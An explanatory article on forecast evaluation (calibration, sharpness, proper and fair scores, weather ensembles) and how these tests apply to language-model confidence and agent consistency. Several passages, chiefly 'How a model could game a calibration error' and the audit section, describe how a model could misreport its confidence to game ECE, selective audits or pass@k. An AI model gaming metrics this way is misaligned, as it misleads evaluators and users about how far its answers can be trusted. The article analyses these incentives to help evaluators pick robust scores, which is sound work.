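*Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, 2022) explains how to read departures from flatness. A U-shape means too many outcomes landed at the edges of the forecasts, so the forecasts were too narrow. A hump in the middle means they were too wide, and a slope usually means they were systematically too high or too low. The paper advises against formal tests of flatness in most applied work, since forecasts are often correlated.

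Gneiting and colleagues used a simulation to show that a flat histogram does not guarantee good forecasts. The computer repeated two steps 10,000 times: it drew a number μ, then drew an outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. The ideal forecaster knew μ and forecast that distribution. The climatological forecaster ignored μ and always gave the long-run distribution of outcomes. The unfocused forecaster mixed the right distribution with a copy shifted one unit up or down at random. The fourth forecaster, based on an example by the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, chose at random between a forecast half a unit too high, one half a unit too low, and one that was too wide.

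| Forecaster | Outcomes inside the 90% interval | Average width of that interval | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 0.61 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 0.63 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 0.78 |

All four had nearly flat histograms, and their 90% intervals contained about 90% of the outcomes. But the intervals differed in width, which is why Gneiting and colleagues wanted to check sharpness after calibration. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up the Brier scores for whether the outcome falls below each possible value, and lower scores are better. Ranking the four by CRPS gave the same order as ranking them by interval width.

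### Expected calibration error

Research on language models often reduces the reliability diagram to one number, the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts the forecasts into bins, commonly ten of equal width, takes the absolute gap between average confidence and observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of forecasts:

ECE = Σ (share of forecasts in the bin) × |average forecast − observed frequency|.

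In the 100-statement example, ECE is 0.20 for both the overconfident model and the cautious one, so it does not show the direction of the error. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, therefore also reports the average of confidence minus correctness, which is positive for an overconfident model. This average shows the direction only if confidence means confidence in the chosen answer. If the overconfident model instead gives the probability that each statement is true, its reports of 1 and 0 average 0.5. Half the statements are true, so the outcomes also average 0.5 and the errors cancel.

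Errors can cancel inside a bin too. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time when its stated confidence is 60%, and right 60% of the time when its stated confidence is 90%, and it uses each figure equally often. In a bin from 50% to 100%, average confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so the measured error is zero. With ten narrower bins, the measured error would be 30 points.

Bin boundaries matter especially for language models, which tend to repeat a few round figures. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) measured GPT-5.2's calibration on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and found relative differences in ECE of up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins. Most of the model's reports sat at values such as 90, 95 and 100%, so a small change in the boundaries moved many answers into different bins. Large differences in calibration can still appear regardless of the number of bins. *Beyond the Final Layer*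 (2025) tried between 5 and 25 bins and found every time that two models were much less well calibrated in other languages than in English.

More bins also mean fewer answers in each, which makes chance variation look like miscalibration. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 70% confidence on ten questions, the share it gets right will differ from 70% by 11 points on average. With 1,000 questions, the average difference is about 1 point. Because ECE takes absolute values, these chance gaps add up instead of cancelling. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) repeatedly drew samples from a set of 771 test items and found an average ECE of 0.263 with 50 items and 0.240 with 500. The standard deviation fell from 0.038 to 0.008. A leaderboard that compared one model's ECE on 50 questions with another's on 500 would therefore be biased against the first.

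Confidence scores can also have a low ECE while barely separating correct answers from incorrect ones. Always quoting the base rate, for example, would give an ECE of zero. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, compared several ways of estimating whether a small model's answers were correct. The model's stated confidence had an ECE of only 0.07, but its resolution was 0.012 and it took just 8 distinct values across 10,705 answers. A classifier trained on the model's internal state had a higher ECE, 0.22, but also a higher resolution, 0.064.

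Stated confidence and the classifier had almost the same Brier scores, 0.15 and 0.16. But miscalibration accounted for 0.07 of the classifier's score, so a perfect correction would bring it down to about 0.09, while stated confidence would hardly improve. The classifier is therefore the better choice for deciding which doubtful answers to send to a human reviewer, at least on this kind of question. About 98% of the answers came from a reading test in which the passage contains the answer.

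*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) also found that stated confidence had lower resolution than a classifier that read the model's internal state. The classifier was also well calibrated, while stated confidence was systematically too high. The two studies differ on which method has the lower calibration error, but both found lower resolution in stated confidence, and later correction cannot add resolution.

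### How a model could game a calibration error

A model trained to minimise ECE could learn to give its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) shows that honest forecasts can get a worse ECE than this. Suppose each event has a different true chance between 1/3 and 2/3, and these chances average 50%. A forecaster who always says 50% has an ECE that shrinks towards zero as the number of events grows. A second forecaster reports every chance exactly. If the evaluator groups only identical forecasts, each of the second forecaster's reports is in its own group. Each outcome is 0 or 1, which is at least 1/3 away from the reported chance, so the ECE is at least 1/3.

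Grouping forecasts into bins reduces this penalty on honesty but doesn't remove the incentive to misreport. Hartline and colleagues prove that, under every calibration measure known when they wrote, replacing all of a forecaster's probabilities with their average never increases the measured error, whatever the outcomes. Averaging can cancel overestimates and underestimates that would otherwise count separately.

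One proposed measure removes the incentive to misreport probabilities. It divides the forecasts into two bins at a boundary, squares the difference between the sum of the forecasts and the sum of the outcomes in each bin, adds the two squares, and averages the result over all possible boundaries. Its expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probabilities, so it would be a better choice than ECE wherever a calibration measure affects a reward. However, it tends towards zero for any calibrated forecaster as the sample grows, including one that always predicts the base rate, so it cannot replace a measure of resolution.

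Forecasters who see outcomes as they go can also offset past errors by misreporting later forecasts. Suppose a model has assigned 70% to ten events and only five have happened. If it then assigns 70% to seven events for which its actual estimate is 100%, and all seven happen, its record at 70% improves to 12 out of 17, or about 71%. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) describes this incentive. It also finds that another measure, U-calibration, can reward forecasters for exaggerating their uncertainty.

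### When the principle holds

Gneiting and colleagues deliberately stated their principle loosely, and partly as a conjecture. In the strong version, maximising sharpness subject to calibration is equivalent to forecasting the true distribution. In a weaker version, no sufficiently calibrated forecaster can be sharper, on average, than the ideal one. Whether either version is true depends on what "calibrated" means.

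One weak definition, marginal calibration, requires only that the average of the forecasts match the overall distribution of outcomes. Machete (2012), in *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts*, gives a counterexample that Gneiting suggested to him. Suppose the outcome is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A forecaster tosses a coin each time and announces either "certainly below 0.5" or "certainly above 0.5". These forecasts average to the right distribution and are sharper than the ideal forecast, but half the time the outcome falls in the range the forecaster ruled out.

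A flat PIT histogram is not enough either, because a forecaster can have one and still be sharper (have a lower average variance) than the ideal forecaster. Pal (2009), in *On a Conjectured Sharpness Principle for Probabilistic Forecasting with Calibration*, offered a proof that this was impossible, but the proof was wrong, and Pal published a counterexample the following year. In it, the forecaster's PIT values lean towards 1 on one kind of occasion and towards 0 on another. The forecaster is wrong both times, but the two slopes cancel in the combined histogram.

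The principle does hold under a stricter definition, autocalibration. A forecaster is autocalibrated if, across all the occasions when it issues a particular forecast, the outcomes are distributed as that forecast states. Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, credits the proof to Tsyplakov in 2011 and derives the principle from a split like Murphy's. For yes-or-no questions, autocalibration means that f equals q, so miscalibration is zero and the Brier score is the average of q(1 − q). This falls as q moves towards 0 or 1, so the sharpest autocalibrated forecaster has the best score. The ordinary definition of calibration for stated probabilities is already autocalibration, so the counterexamples matter mainly when a model forecasts numbers.

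A more practical difficulty is that hardly any forecaster is perfectly calibrated. Pohle gives an example in which requiring perfect calibration first would select the worse of two forecasters. The outcome is the sum of two independent random parts, each with variance 1. The first forecaster always predicts the long-run average, and so is autocalibrated with a mean squared error of 2. The second observes the first part plus noise with variance 0.5 and reports that observation as the forecast. This forecaster is miscalibrated because they trust the noisy signal too much, but their error is only 1.5. Allowing for the noise would reduce it to 1.33.

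Pohle therefore proposes a more general goal: minimise miscalibration and maximise resolution together. This is the same as minimising a proper score, by Murphy's split, and it also applies to miscalibrated forecasts and single-number predictions. Sharpness remains useful because an evaluator can measure it without any outcomes, whereas estimating resolution for whole distributions takes a lot of data.

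Relaxing the calibration requirement creates a different problem by rewarding exaggeration up to the allowed limit. Suppose a benchmark accepts any model with an ECE of at most 0.05 and then ranks the accepted models by sharpness. In the 100-statement example, the honest model reports 0.8 and 0.2. A model with the same knowledge could report 0.85 and 0.15, still be accepted, and rank higher, although its Brier score is slightly worse, at 0.1625 instead of 0.16. It is safer to rank by a proper score and publish miscalibration and resolution beside it as diagnostics.

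### The forecaster's dilemma

Even a proper score fails if the evaluator chooses the cases after seeing what happened. If only disasters count, a forecaster does best by always predicting one. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes how forecasts get public attention only after a disaster. After the 2008 financial crisis, the press celebrated economists who had predicted it. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter over the L'Aquila earthquake, though an appeals court later acquitted the scientists.

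The simulation compares a forecaster who has the best available information, one who always gives the long-run distribution, and an "extremist" who adds 2.5 to each of the first forecaster's forecasts. The table shows the mean squared error over all 10,000 cases and over the highest 5% of outcomes.

| Forecaster | All cases | Highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Best informed | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Long-run distribution | 0.99 | 4.30 |
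| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is by far the worst overall but the best on the extreme cases. The same reversal occurred with the CRPS and the log score. The reversal does not occur when outcomes are highly predictable, because the well-informed forecaster can then predict the extremes.

The cause is that selecting or weighting cases by outcome makes a proper score improper. Suppose a benchmark counts a case ten times if a rare failure happens and once if it does not. For a failure with a 5% chance, the report with the best expected Brier score is

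(10 × 0.05) / (10 × 0.05 + 0.95) = 34%.

If cases without a failure do not count at all, the best report is 100%.

Grouping cases by forecast does not have this effect. If an evaluator examines only the cases in which a model gave at least a 20% chance of failure, a calibrated model will still look calibrated. To emphasise extreme values without encouraging exaggeration, Lerch and colleagues recommend weighting the thresholds inside the score. One version of the CRPS scores only the forecast probabilities of exceeding high thresholds, but does so in every case, including those without extreme outcomes. In the simulation, this version gave the best-informed forecaster a score of 0.018 and the extremist 0.575, where lower is better.

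An audit that collects only a model's confident mistakes has the same flaw. It helps find out what went wrong, but it omits the confident answers that were right, so it cannot show whether the confidence was justified. Suppose model A claims 95% confidence in 1,000 answers and 950 are right, while model B claims 95% in 100 answers and 80 are right. The audit finds 50 confident mistakes by A and 20 by B. A looks worse, although it is perfectly calibrated and B is overconfident by 15 percentage points.

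Training on such an audit would push stated confidence down. For wrong answers, the Brier loss is the square of the stated confidence, so a model minimizes it by stating zero confidence, however much it knows. If the audit covers only mistakes made with at least 90% confidence, a model can avoid it by never stating more than 89%. An auditor can prevent both effects by selecting answers by their stated confidence before checking them, and then counting both right and wrong answers.

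## Reading repeated samples as weather forecasters read an ensemble

The methods so far apply to models that state a probability. Many language models give only an answer, so users see the uncertainty only if they ask the same question again. Weather forecasters have the same problem because each run of a simulation produces only one forecast. They run the simulation many times with small differences and use the whole set of forecasts, called an ensemble, to estimate what might happen.

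One run is not enough because forecasters can observe only part of the current weather, even the best models are imperfect, and small initial errors can grow quickly (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023, *GenCast*). The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs 50 forecasts, called members, at a time. It varies the starting conditions to represent what the observations leave uncertain, and adds random perturbations to the model itself (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024, *AIFS-CRPS*).

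Users can judge how far to trust the forecast by how widely its members spread. Price and colleagues tested GenCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, on Typhoon Hagibis, which struck Japan in October 2019. The predicted tracks covered a wide area a week before landfall and a small one by the last day. A relief agency can treat the share of members that predict a disaster as the probability of that disaster. If preparing costs a twentieth of the loss it would prevent, the agency should prepare whenever that probability exceeds 5%, such as when three of 50 members (6%) predict a storm.

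Averaging the members would discard this information. Hess (2025), in *Radar Maxima*, describes a 20-member German forecast for one hour of 27 June 2024. The average of the members peaked at 18.2 mm of rain, while radar showed up to 92.3 mm. Some members forecast downpours of up to 131 mm, but the exact location of such storms is hard to predict, and averaging members that put them in different places lowers the peaks.

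### Two tests of an ensemble's spread

The spread is useful only if it is about the right size. Forecasters can check this with a rank histogram, for which they sort the members from lowest to highest and record where the outcome falls among them. Ten members leave eleven possible places, including below all of them and above all of them. If the outcome behaves like one more member, it is equally likely to land in each place, and over many forecasts the histogram is flat.

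Forecasters read the shape of a rank histogram as they read that of a PIT histogram. A U-shape suggests too little spread, a dome suggests too much, and a slope suggests a bias in one direction. Thomas Hamill's *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001) warns against relying on the shape alone. As with PIT values, a flat histogram can mislead, and a U-shape can come from a bias that changes with conditions. For example, if an ensemble is too warm in winter and too cold in summer, outcomes will pile up at both ends of the histogram. Widening the ensemble would hide this bias without removing it.

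The other test, the spread-error relation, compares the ensemble's variance with its actual errors. Suppose the outcome and the M members are independent draws from a distribution with variance σ². The outcome differs from the distribution's mean with variance σ², and the average of the members differs from it with variance σ²/M. The expected squared error of the ensemble mean is therefore

σ² + σ²/M = (M + 1)/M × σ².

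Over many forecasts, the average squared error of the mean of an M-member ensemble should equal (M + 1)/M times the average ensemble variance, where each variance uses M − 1 as its divisor. The factor is 1.5 for two members and 1.02 for 50. If ten members have an average variance of 4, their mean should have an average squared error of 4.4. If the actual error is 9, the ensemble is overconfident. Forecasters usually divide the expected error by the actual error and take the square root, which they call the spread-skill ratio. Here it is √(4.4/9) = 0.70. A value below 1 indicates too little spread, and a value above 1 too much.

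Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, point out that a constant bias also lowers the ratio, because it adds to the error but not to the spread. They also show that an ensemble can pass both tests and still be unreliable. Suppose a temperature differs from its seasonal average by s + e, where s is predictable, e is not, and the two are independent and normally distributed, each with a variance of 1. A reliable ensemble would centre on s and have a variance of 1. Another ensemble doubles every predicted departure, so that it centres on 2s, and has a variance of 2. Its centre misses the outcome by e − s, which also has a variance of 2, so its spread matches its error and its rank histogram is flat. Yet the heatwaves it predicts are typically twice as intense as they should be.

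The fault shows up in the long-run variance, which is 6 for the members and only 2 for the outcomes. Dirkson and Buehner therefore recommend three other checks: whether members and outcomes have the same long-run average, whether they have the same long-run variance, and whether members correlate with each other as strongly as they do with the outcome. They warn that adjusting an ensemble only to pass the usual tests can make its forecasts worse.

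### A score that gives credit for spread

A developer who wants to train or rank models also needs a score. The CRPS, which adds up Brier scores over every threshold, can also be written using only distances:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|.

Here y is the outcome, X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast, and E denotes an average. The first term is the average distance between the members and the outcome. The second is half the average distance between members, and subtracting it gives the forecast credit for its spread.

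Suppose an outcome is equally likely to be 0 or 10. The table compares three large ensembles. Lower scores are better.

| Members | Average distance from outcome | Credit for spread | CRPS | Squared error, member by member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 25 |
| Half at 0, half at 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 50 |
| Half at −10, half at 20 | 15 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 250 |

The second ensemble matches the true distribution and has the best CRPS. Its members are no closer to the outcome than those of the first, so its advantage over the first comes entirely from the credit for spread. The third ensemble gets more credit for spread, but its members are so much further from the outcome that its score is worse than the second's. The factor of one half is essential because, with full credit, the second and third ensembles would both score zero and the score would not penalize excessive spread.

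Scoring each member separately with squared error reverses the ranking of the first two ensembles. The average score is the squared error of the ensemble mean plus the variance of the members, which is 25 + 0 for the first ensemble and 25 + 25 for the second. Because any spread adds to the loss, training on this score would push a model towards always answering 5, a value that never occurs.

### Correcting for a small number of samples

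With few members, the usual way of computing the CRPS gives too little credit for spread. It averages the distance between members over all M² pairs, but M of those pairs match a member with itself and have a distance of zero, which halves the credit when there are two members. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* (2026) notes that the uncorrected score rewards overconfident forecasts.

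The same problem affects yes-or-no questions. Suppose an event has a 70% chance and a model answers "yes" with probability q in each run. If the evaluator uses the share of "yes" answers in M runs as the forecast, the expected Brier score is

(q − 0.7)² + 0.21 + q(1 − q)/M.

The last term penalises sampling variation and shrinks as q approaches 0 or 1. Without it, the best q would be 0.7. With ten runs the best q is 0.72, with three it is 0.8, and with two it is 0.9. With a single run the formula reduces to 0.7 − 0.4q, the same as absolute error, so the model does best by always answering "yes". That suits a user who wants only the most likely answer, but a user who repeats the question then can't tell how much doubt the model has.

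To correct the CRPS, the evaluator divides the sum of the distances by M(M − 1) instead of M². To correct the Brier score, the evaluator subtracts k(M − k)/(M²(M − 1)), where k is the number of "yes" answers. *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts* (Ferro, 2014) calls such scores fair because they reward ensembles whose members behave as though they and the outcome came from the same distribution.

With two members, the fair CRPS is zero if the outcome lies between them, and otherwise equals the distance from the outcome to the nearer one. A model that wrote both guesses in one reply could get a perfect score of zero every time by giving one tiny number and one huge one. When the runs are independent, a distribution that wide often puts both members on the same side, far from the outcome. An evaluator should therefore collect the samples in separate runs.

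The correction is not always appropriate. *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014) advises using a fair score to judge the distribution behind the members, and an ordinary proper score to judge a forecast made from them. If an app shows its users that seven of ten runs produced "yes", the ordinary Brier score measures the forecast they receive. The direction of the error depends on the score. When forecasters fit a normal distribution to a few members, the uncorrected log score favours ensembles with too much spread.

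### What squared error did to AI weather models

AI weather models offer a natural experiment on how a training score affects spread. The first generation produced a single forecast and was trained on squared error. Lang and colleagues describe the resulting "double penalty" for a misplaced storm. The model loses points where it predicted the storm and again where the storm occurred. Forecasting a weaker storm spread across both places loses fewer points, so the models learned to blur their forecasts, especially at longer range.

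An ensemble made from such a model still has too little spread. Price and colleagues built one from GraphCast, an earlier squared-error model, by varying its starting conditions and adding random perturbations to improve the spread. The ensemble was still consistently overconfident, with U-shaped rank histograms and spread-skill ratios below 1. It had a better CRPS than the ECMWF ensemble on only 27% of the targets, each a combination of variable, altitude and lead time.

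GenCast learns to produce possible weather states rather than their average. At each step, it gradually refines random noise into a weather state, so different noise leads to a different forecast. On weather from 2019, its CRPS was significantly better than the ECMWF ensemble's on 97.4% of 1,320 targets. Its spread-skill ratios were usually close to 1, and its rank histograms were mostly flat.

GenCast differs from GraphCast in other ways too, so the training score may not explain the whole improvement. Two ECMWF models allow a closer comparison. AIFS was trained on squared error. AIFS-CRPS largely keeps its architecture but adds random noise and is trained with a nearly fair CRPS on ensembles of two or four members. AIFS forecasts lost fine detail further ahead, while AIFS-CRPS forecasts kept a realistic level of detail. AIFS-CRPS also improved on ECMWF's physics-based ensemble by 5–20%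 for most variables in the lower and middle atmosphere.

Lang and colleagues did not use the fully fair CRPS because, if every member but one equals the outcome, the last member can take any value without affecting the score. They instead combined 95% of the fair CRPS with 5% of the ordinary CRPS. The resulting ensemble had too much spread for some variables outside the tropics. They suspect this came from the starting perturbations, which ECMWF had designed for its physics-based model. A proper training score therefore does not guarantee the right spread once someone changes how the model receives its inputs.

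*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes FGN, a newer Google DeepMind model trained on the fair CRPS with only two samples per case. Disagreement among FGN's four separately trained networks represents uncertainty about the model itself, and random noise within each network represents the remaining uncertainty. FGN's CRPS was 6.5% better than GenCast's on average, and its spread-skill ratio stayed close to 1 at every lead time.

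### Forecasting record heat

Rare extremes are a demanding test of a forecast because a model that predicts the average will understate them. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared forecasts of 2022 land temperatures from operational versions of GenCast and FGN, the ECMWF ensemble, and a version of the ECMWF ensemble with its centre and spread statistically corrected using past errors. They counted a temperature as a record if it exceeded the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and hour. The CRPS, Brier score and frequency figures are for forecasts three days ahead, and the share of missed records covers forecasts from 12 hours to five days ahead.

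| Measure | ECMWF | Corrected ECMWF | GenCast | FGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in CRPS over ECMWF, all temperatures | – | 14% | 17% | 25% |
| Improvement in Brier score over ECMWF, records | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Records hotter than every member | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |
| Actual records per record forecast | 1.48 | 0.72 | about 0.95 | about 0.97 |

The ECMWF ensemble had too little spread, with a spread-skill ratio of 0.65–0.7 at short lead times and about 0.88 at five days. During the July 2022 heatwave, the temperature in London was higher than all 50 ensemble members had forecast, even 12 hours ahead.

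The corrected ensemble shows why an evaluator should not judge models by missed records alone. It missed as few records as the AI models did, but it predicted records too often, and only 72 occurred for every 100 it forecast. Counting only the cases where a record occurred leaves out those false alarms, which is the forecaster's dilemma again. The Brier score includes them, and both AI models scored better on it than the corrected ensemble.

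The results also depend on which dataset is treated as the true weather. Wessel and colleagues used ECMWF's operational estimate for their main comparison, then repeated it with ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. The two datasets contained 795,818 and 622,799 record-breaking cases, but only 317,268 in common. Against ERA5, the AI models' lead on records was inconsistent, and their spread looked almost as inadequate as ECMWF's. Measurements from 5,778 weather stations supported the main result. Against these, the AI models' Brier scores for records were 7–19% better than ECMWF's.

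Mistakes in a language-model benchmark's answer key would create a similar problem. They add to a model's apparent error but not to its spread, so the model looks more overconfident than it is. When weather forecasters know how inaccurate their observations are, they subtract the variance of the observation error before comparing spread with error.

### Applying the tests to language models

An evaluator can use a rank histogram on any set of questions with numerical answers. For example, the evaluator could ask a model for the length of each of 500 rivers in ten separate runs, then find where each true length falls among the ten answers. If the samples reflect the model's uncertainty, the true length should fall outside their range for 2/11 of the rivers, or about 18%. If it falls outside for 60%, the samples are much too close together. Models often repeat round numbers, so the evaluator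 should break ties at random. The fair CRPS can score the same samples.

Answers in words have no natural order, so researchers measure agreement instead. Self-consistency, a method introduced in 2022, samples several chains of reasoning and returns the most common final answer. The share of samples that agree with that answer can also measure confidence.

Semantic entropy, which researchers at Oxford presented in *Nature* in 2024, uses more of the distribution. It groups answers by meaning, as Nakkiran and colleagues later did, and computes −Σ p ln p, where p is each group's share of the samples. If seven of ten answers mean Paris and three mean Lyon, the result is 0.61. If all ten mean Paris, the result is zero, however they are worded. Without the grouping, ten differently worded answers that all mean Paris would give 2.30, because differences in wording would count as uncertainty.

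0.61 is also the expected log loss of an honest 70% forecast. Semantic entropy therefore estimates the model's expected log loss if its sample shares are the right probabilities. Under the same condition, half the average distance between samples estimates the expected CRPS. Both estimates use only the model's output, so the evaluator still has to compare them with real errors.

The idea behind the spread-error relation gives a simple test of whether a model's samples vary enough. If the correct answer behaves like one more sample, two samples should agree with each other as often as one sample agrees with the correct answer. For example, if a model answers A in 70% of runs and B in 30%, two runs will agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. If A is correct on 70% of such questions and B on 30%, a single run will also be right 58% of the time. A model whose samples agree in 80% of pairs but are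 right only 60% of the time has too little spread. As with weather ensembles, the two averages can match even when the model is unreliable, because overconfidence on some topics can cancel excessive caution on others, so the evaluator should check each topic separately.

A small number of samples can also make an honest model look overconfident in a reliability diagram. Suppose every event in a test has a 70% chance, and a model answers "yes" in 70% of its runs. With two runs per question, it will answer "yes" both times on 49% of the questions. The evaluator would record these as 100% forecasts, but only 70% of those events would happen. More runs per question reduce this effect.

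### What models learn about their own accuracy

Developers could use agreement among samples to decide when a model abstains, or even as a training reward, but both uses assume that agreement indicates accuracy. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) tested whether models can learn to judge their accuracy directly in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*. They trained each of ten small open-weight models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how likely it was to answer correctly. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test questions came from different categories than the training questions.

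The researchers read the probability that the model assigned to each option instead of drawing repeated samples. This probability is how often the model would choose that option at temperature 1. Accuracy was the probability of the correct option. Consistency was 1 minus the ratio of the entropy of the option probabilities to its maximum, so it is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one option is certain. If a model gives 97% to a wrong answer and 1% to each of the other three, its accuracy is 1% but its consistency is 0.88.

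Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). Afterwards, the output of a predictor attached to the model's internal state had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy on the test questions. Part of that gain may come from switching from confidence written in text to a reading of the internal state.

The predictor learned different things on different subjects. For one model, Qwen3.5-9B, predicted accuracy on medical questions correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with actual accuracy (0.81). The prediction was far too high on many questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong answer. It also never fell below 25%, the success rate of random guessing, although the model did worse than that on many questions. On arithmetic, predicted accuracy correlated more strongly with actual accuracy (0.99) than with consistency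 (0.84).

Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how similar the test questions were to the training questions. The arithmetic categories were closely related, while the medical test covered new topics such as ophthalmology. When they gave science and medical questions to models trained on arithmetic, confidence again followed consistency. Across 38,581 test questions, confidence moved further from accuracy and closer to consistency as the questions became less like the training data.

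A likely reason is that a model has no direct access to the truth. If its training text contained a false claim, it may be as confident in that claim as in a true one, and its internal signal can be the same for both. Training can teach a model to recognize a kind of question it often gets wrong, but this applies only to similar questions. Weather corrections have a comparable limitation. Wessel and colleagues found that a correction fitted to one estimate of past weather gave no overall advantage when checked against the other.

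The study covers only small, compressed models answering without step-by-step reasoning, so larger models may learn more general signals. But it gives developers a reason to test confidence training on unfamiliar topics, because tests on familiar ones could miss the model's most consistent mistakes.

### Where the analogy fails

Weather services design their ensembles to represent uncertainty and can compare them with new observations every day. A language model's samples are drawn from its next-token probabilities, which need not match the chance that an answer is correct. Nakkiran and colleagues found a good match in models that had only been pretrained, but it often disappeared after reinforcement learning. The samples also usually start from the same prompt, whereas a weather ensemble varies its starting conditions. Rewording the question or changing the documents supplied with it would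 be more like a weather ensemble, although that also tests how sensitive the model is to wording.

An evaluator could raise the temperature until samples disagree as often as they are wrong, but no single temperature can correct the model's confidence on every question. Suppose a model gives 99% to a wrong answer on one question and an accurate 70% to the leading answer on another. At temperature 2, these become 91% and 60%. The model is still badly overconfident on the first question and is now too cautious on the second. Evaluators should choose the temperature on one set of questions, test it on another, and report it with any measure of agreement.

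Taking more samples measures a model's output more precisely but cannot expose an error that the model makes every time. Weather ensembles can fail in this way too, as the London forecast did, but forecasters soon see the mistake when they check the thermometer. Someone has to check a language model's answers against an independent source. Asking other models may help if they make different mistakes, but models trained on similar text may agree on the same false answer.

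## Deciding when variation between runs is a fault

Variation between a model's samples can express honest doubt, but some of it is plainly a fault. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 prompts that most people would find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The prompts come in families of four, each built from one seed prompt. The five best models solved every family at least once in four tries, but their average score fell to 85.8% when every try had to succeed.

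Researchers call the first kind of score pass@k, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds. The stricter score is pass^k, the chance that all k succeed, which Kelly and colleagues adapted from a 2024 paper by Shunyu Yao and others. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

When p is 0.97, pass@4 is almost exactly 100% and pass^4 is 89%. An evaluator with more than k runs can estimate pass^k as the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. If four of five runs succeed, for example, both runs succeed in six of the ten possible pairs, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%. Squaring the 80% success rate would give 64%, but this method overestimates pass^2 on average.

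Comparing pass@4 and pass^4 shows whether a model fails at random or always on the same questions. Suppose two models each get 97% on single tries at a 100-question test. One has a 97% chance on every question, so its pass@4 is about 100% and its pass^4 is 89%. The other always gets the same three questions wrong, so it scores 97% on both. The best models in Kelly and colleagues' test were more like the first, in that they could solve each family but didn't do so every time.

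### Why easy questions leave little room for doubt

The picture of the mugs contains everything needed to count them. Someone who looks carefully should be almost certain of the answer, so the unavoidable part of the Brier score, p(1 − p), is close to zero. If a model says four in one run and five in the next, the variation doesn't reflect anything uncertain about the mugs.

The model may still be unable to see the picture clearly. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. A model that misreads pictures would serve its users better by saying it is unsure, but neither pass@k nor pass^k rewards this.

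The scores also overstate how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed prompt only if at least one of five test models got it wrong at least once in four runs. This filter is fairly loose, since a prompt would still have a 46% chance of being kept if all five models had a 97% chance of success per run. But it removes the tasks that models never get wrong, so the benchmark is better suited to comparing models than to estimating how often they fail in daily use.

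Both scores distort behaviour when the answer is uncertain. If a well-calibrated model thinks answer A is 70% likely and B is 30% likely, always answering A gives it an expected score of 70% on both pass@4 and pass^4. If it instead samples A and B in proportion to its belief, its expected pass@4 rises to 92% and its expected pass^4 falls to 17%. The model maximises pass@4 by answering A only 57% of the time, which overstates its doubt, and maximises pass^4 by answering A every time, which hides that doubt.

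### Consistency as engineers understand it

Agents are models that carry out tasks with tools, such as searching the web or changing a booking. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose twelve measures for them, including one called outcome consistency. For a task on which the agent succeeds with probability p, it is

(2p − 1)² = 1 − 4p(1 − p).

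The score is 1 minus the ratio of the outcome's variance to the largest variance a yes-or-no outcome can have. It is 0.16 if the agent succeeds 70% of the time and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, but so does an agent that always fails, even if it fails in a different way each time, because the formula uses only success and failure.

Rabanser and colleagues did this deliberately, to measure reliability separately from ability. They take their reasoning from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where a fault can kill people. Flight software must respond the same way to the same conditions, because engineers cannot plan around a system that behaves well only on average. Similarly, an agent that always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks is easier to manage than one with a 60% chance on each, because its owner can find the tasks it fails and give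 them to someone else.

One of their examples is an airline's customer service agent that approves a refund in three of five identical requests. The policy and the facts are the same each time, so at least two of the five customers get the wrong decision, whichever decision is right. Here the engineers' view is convincing, and it would hold even if the policy were ambiguous. Suppose the agent assigns approval a 70% chance of being correct. Always approving would be right 70% of the time, but approving a random 70% of requests would be right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). The agent should make the better decision every time and report its uncertainty separately.

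Rabanser and colleagues accept that consistency is not always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time is of little use, and training for consistency may discourage a model from exploring new strategies. They suggest that users leave out or reweight the consistency measure in such cases.

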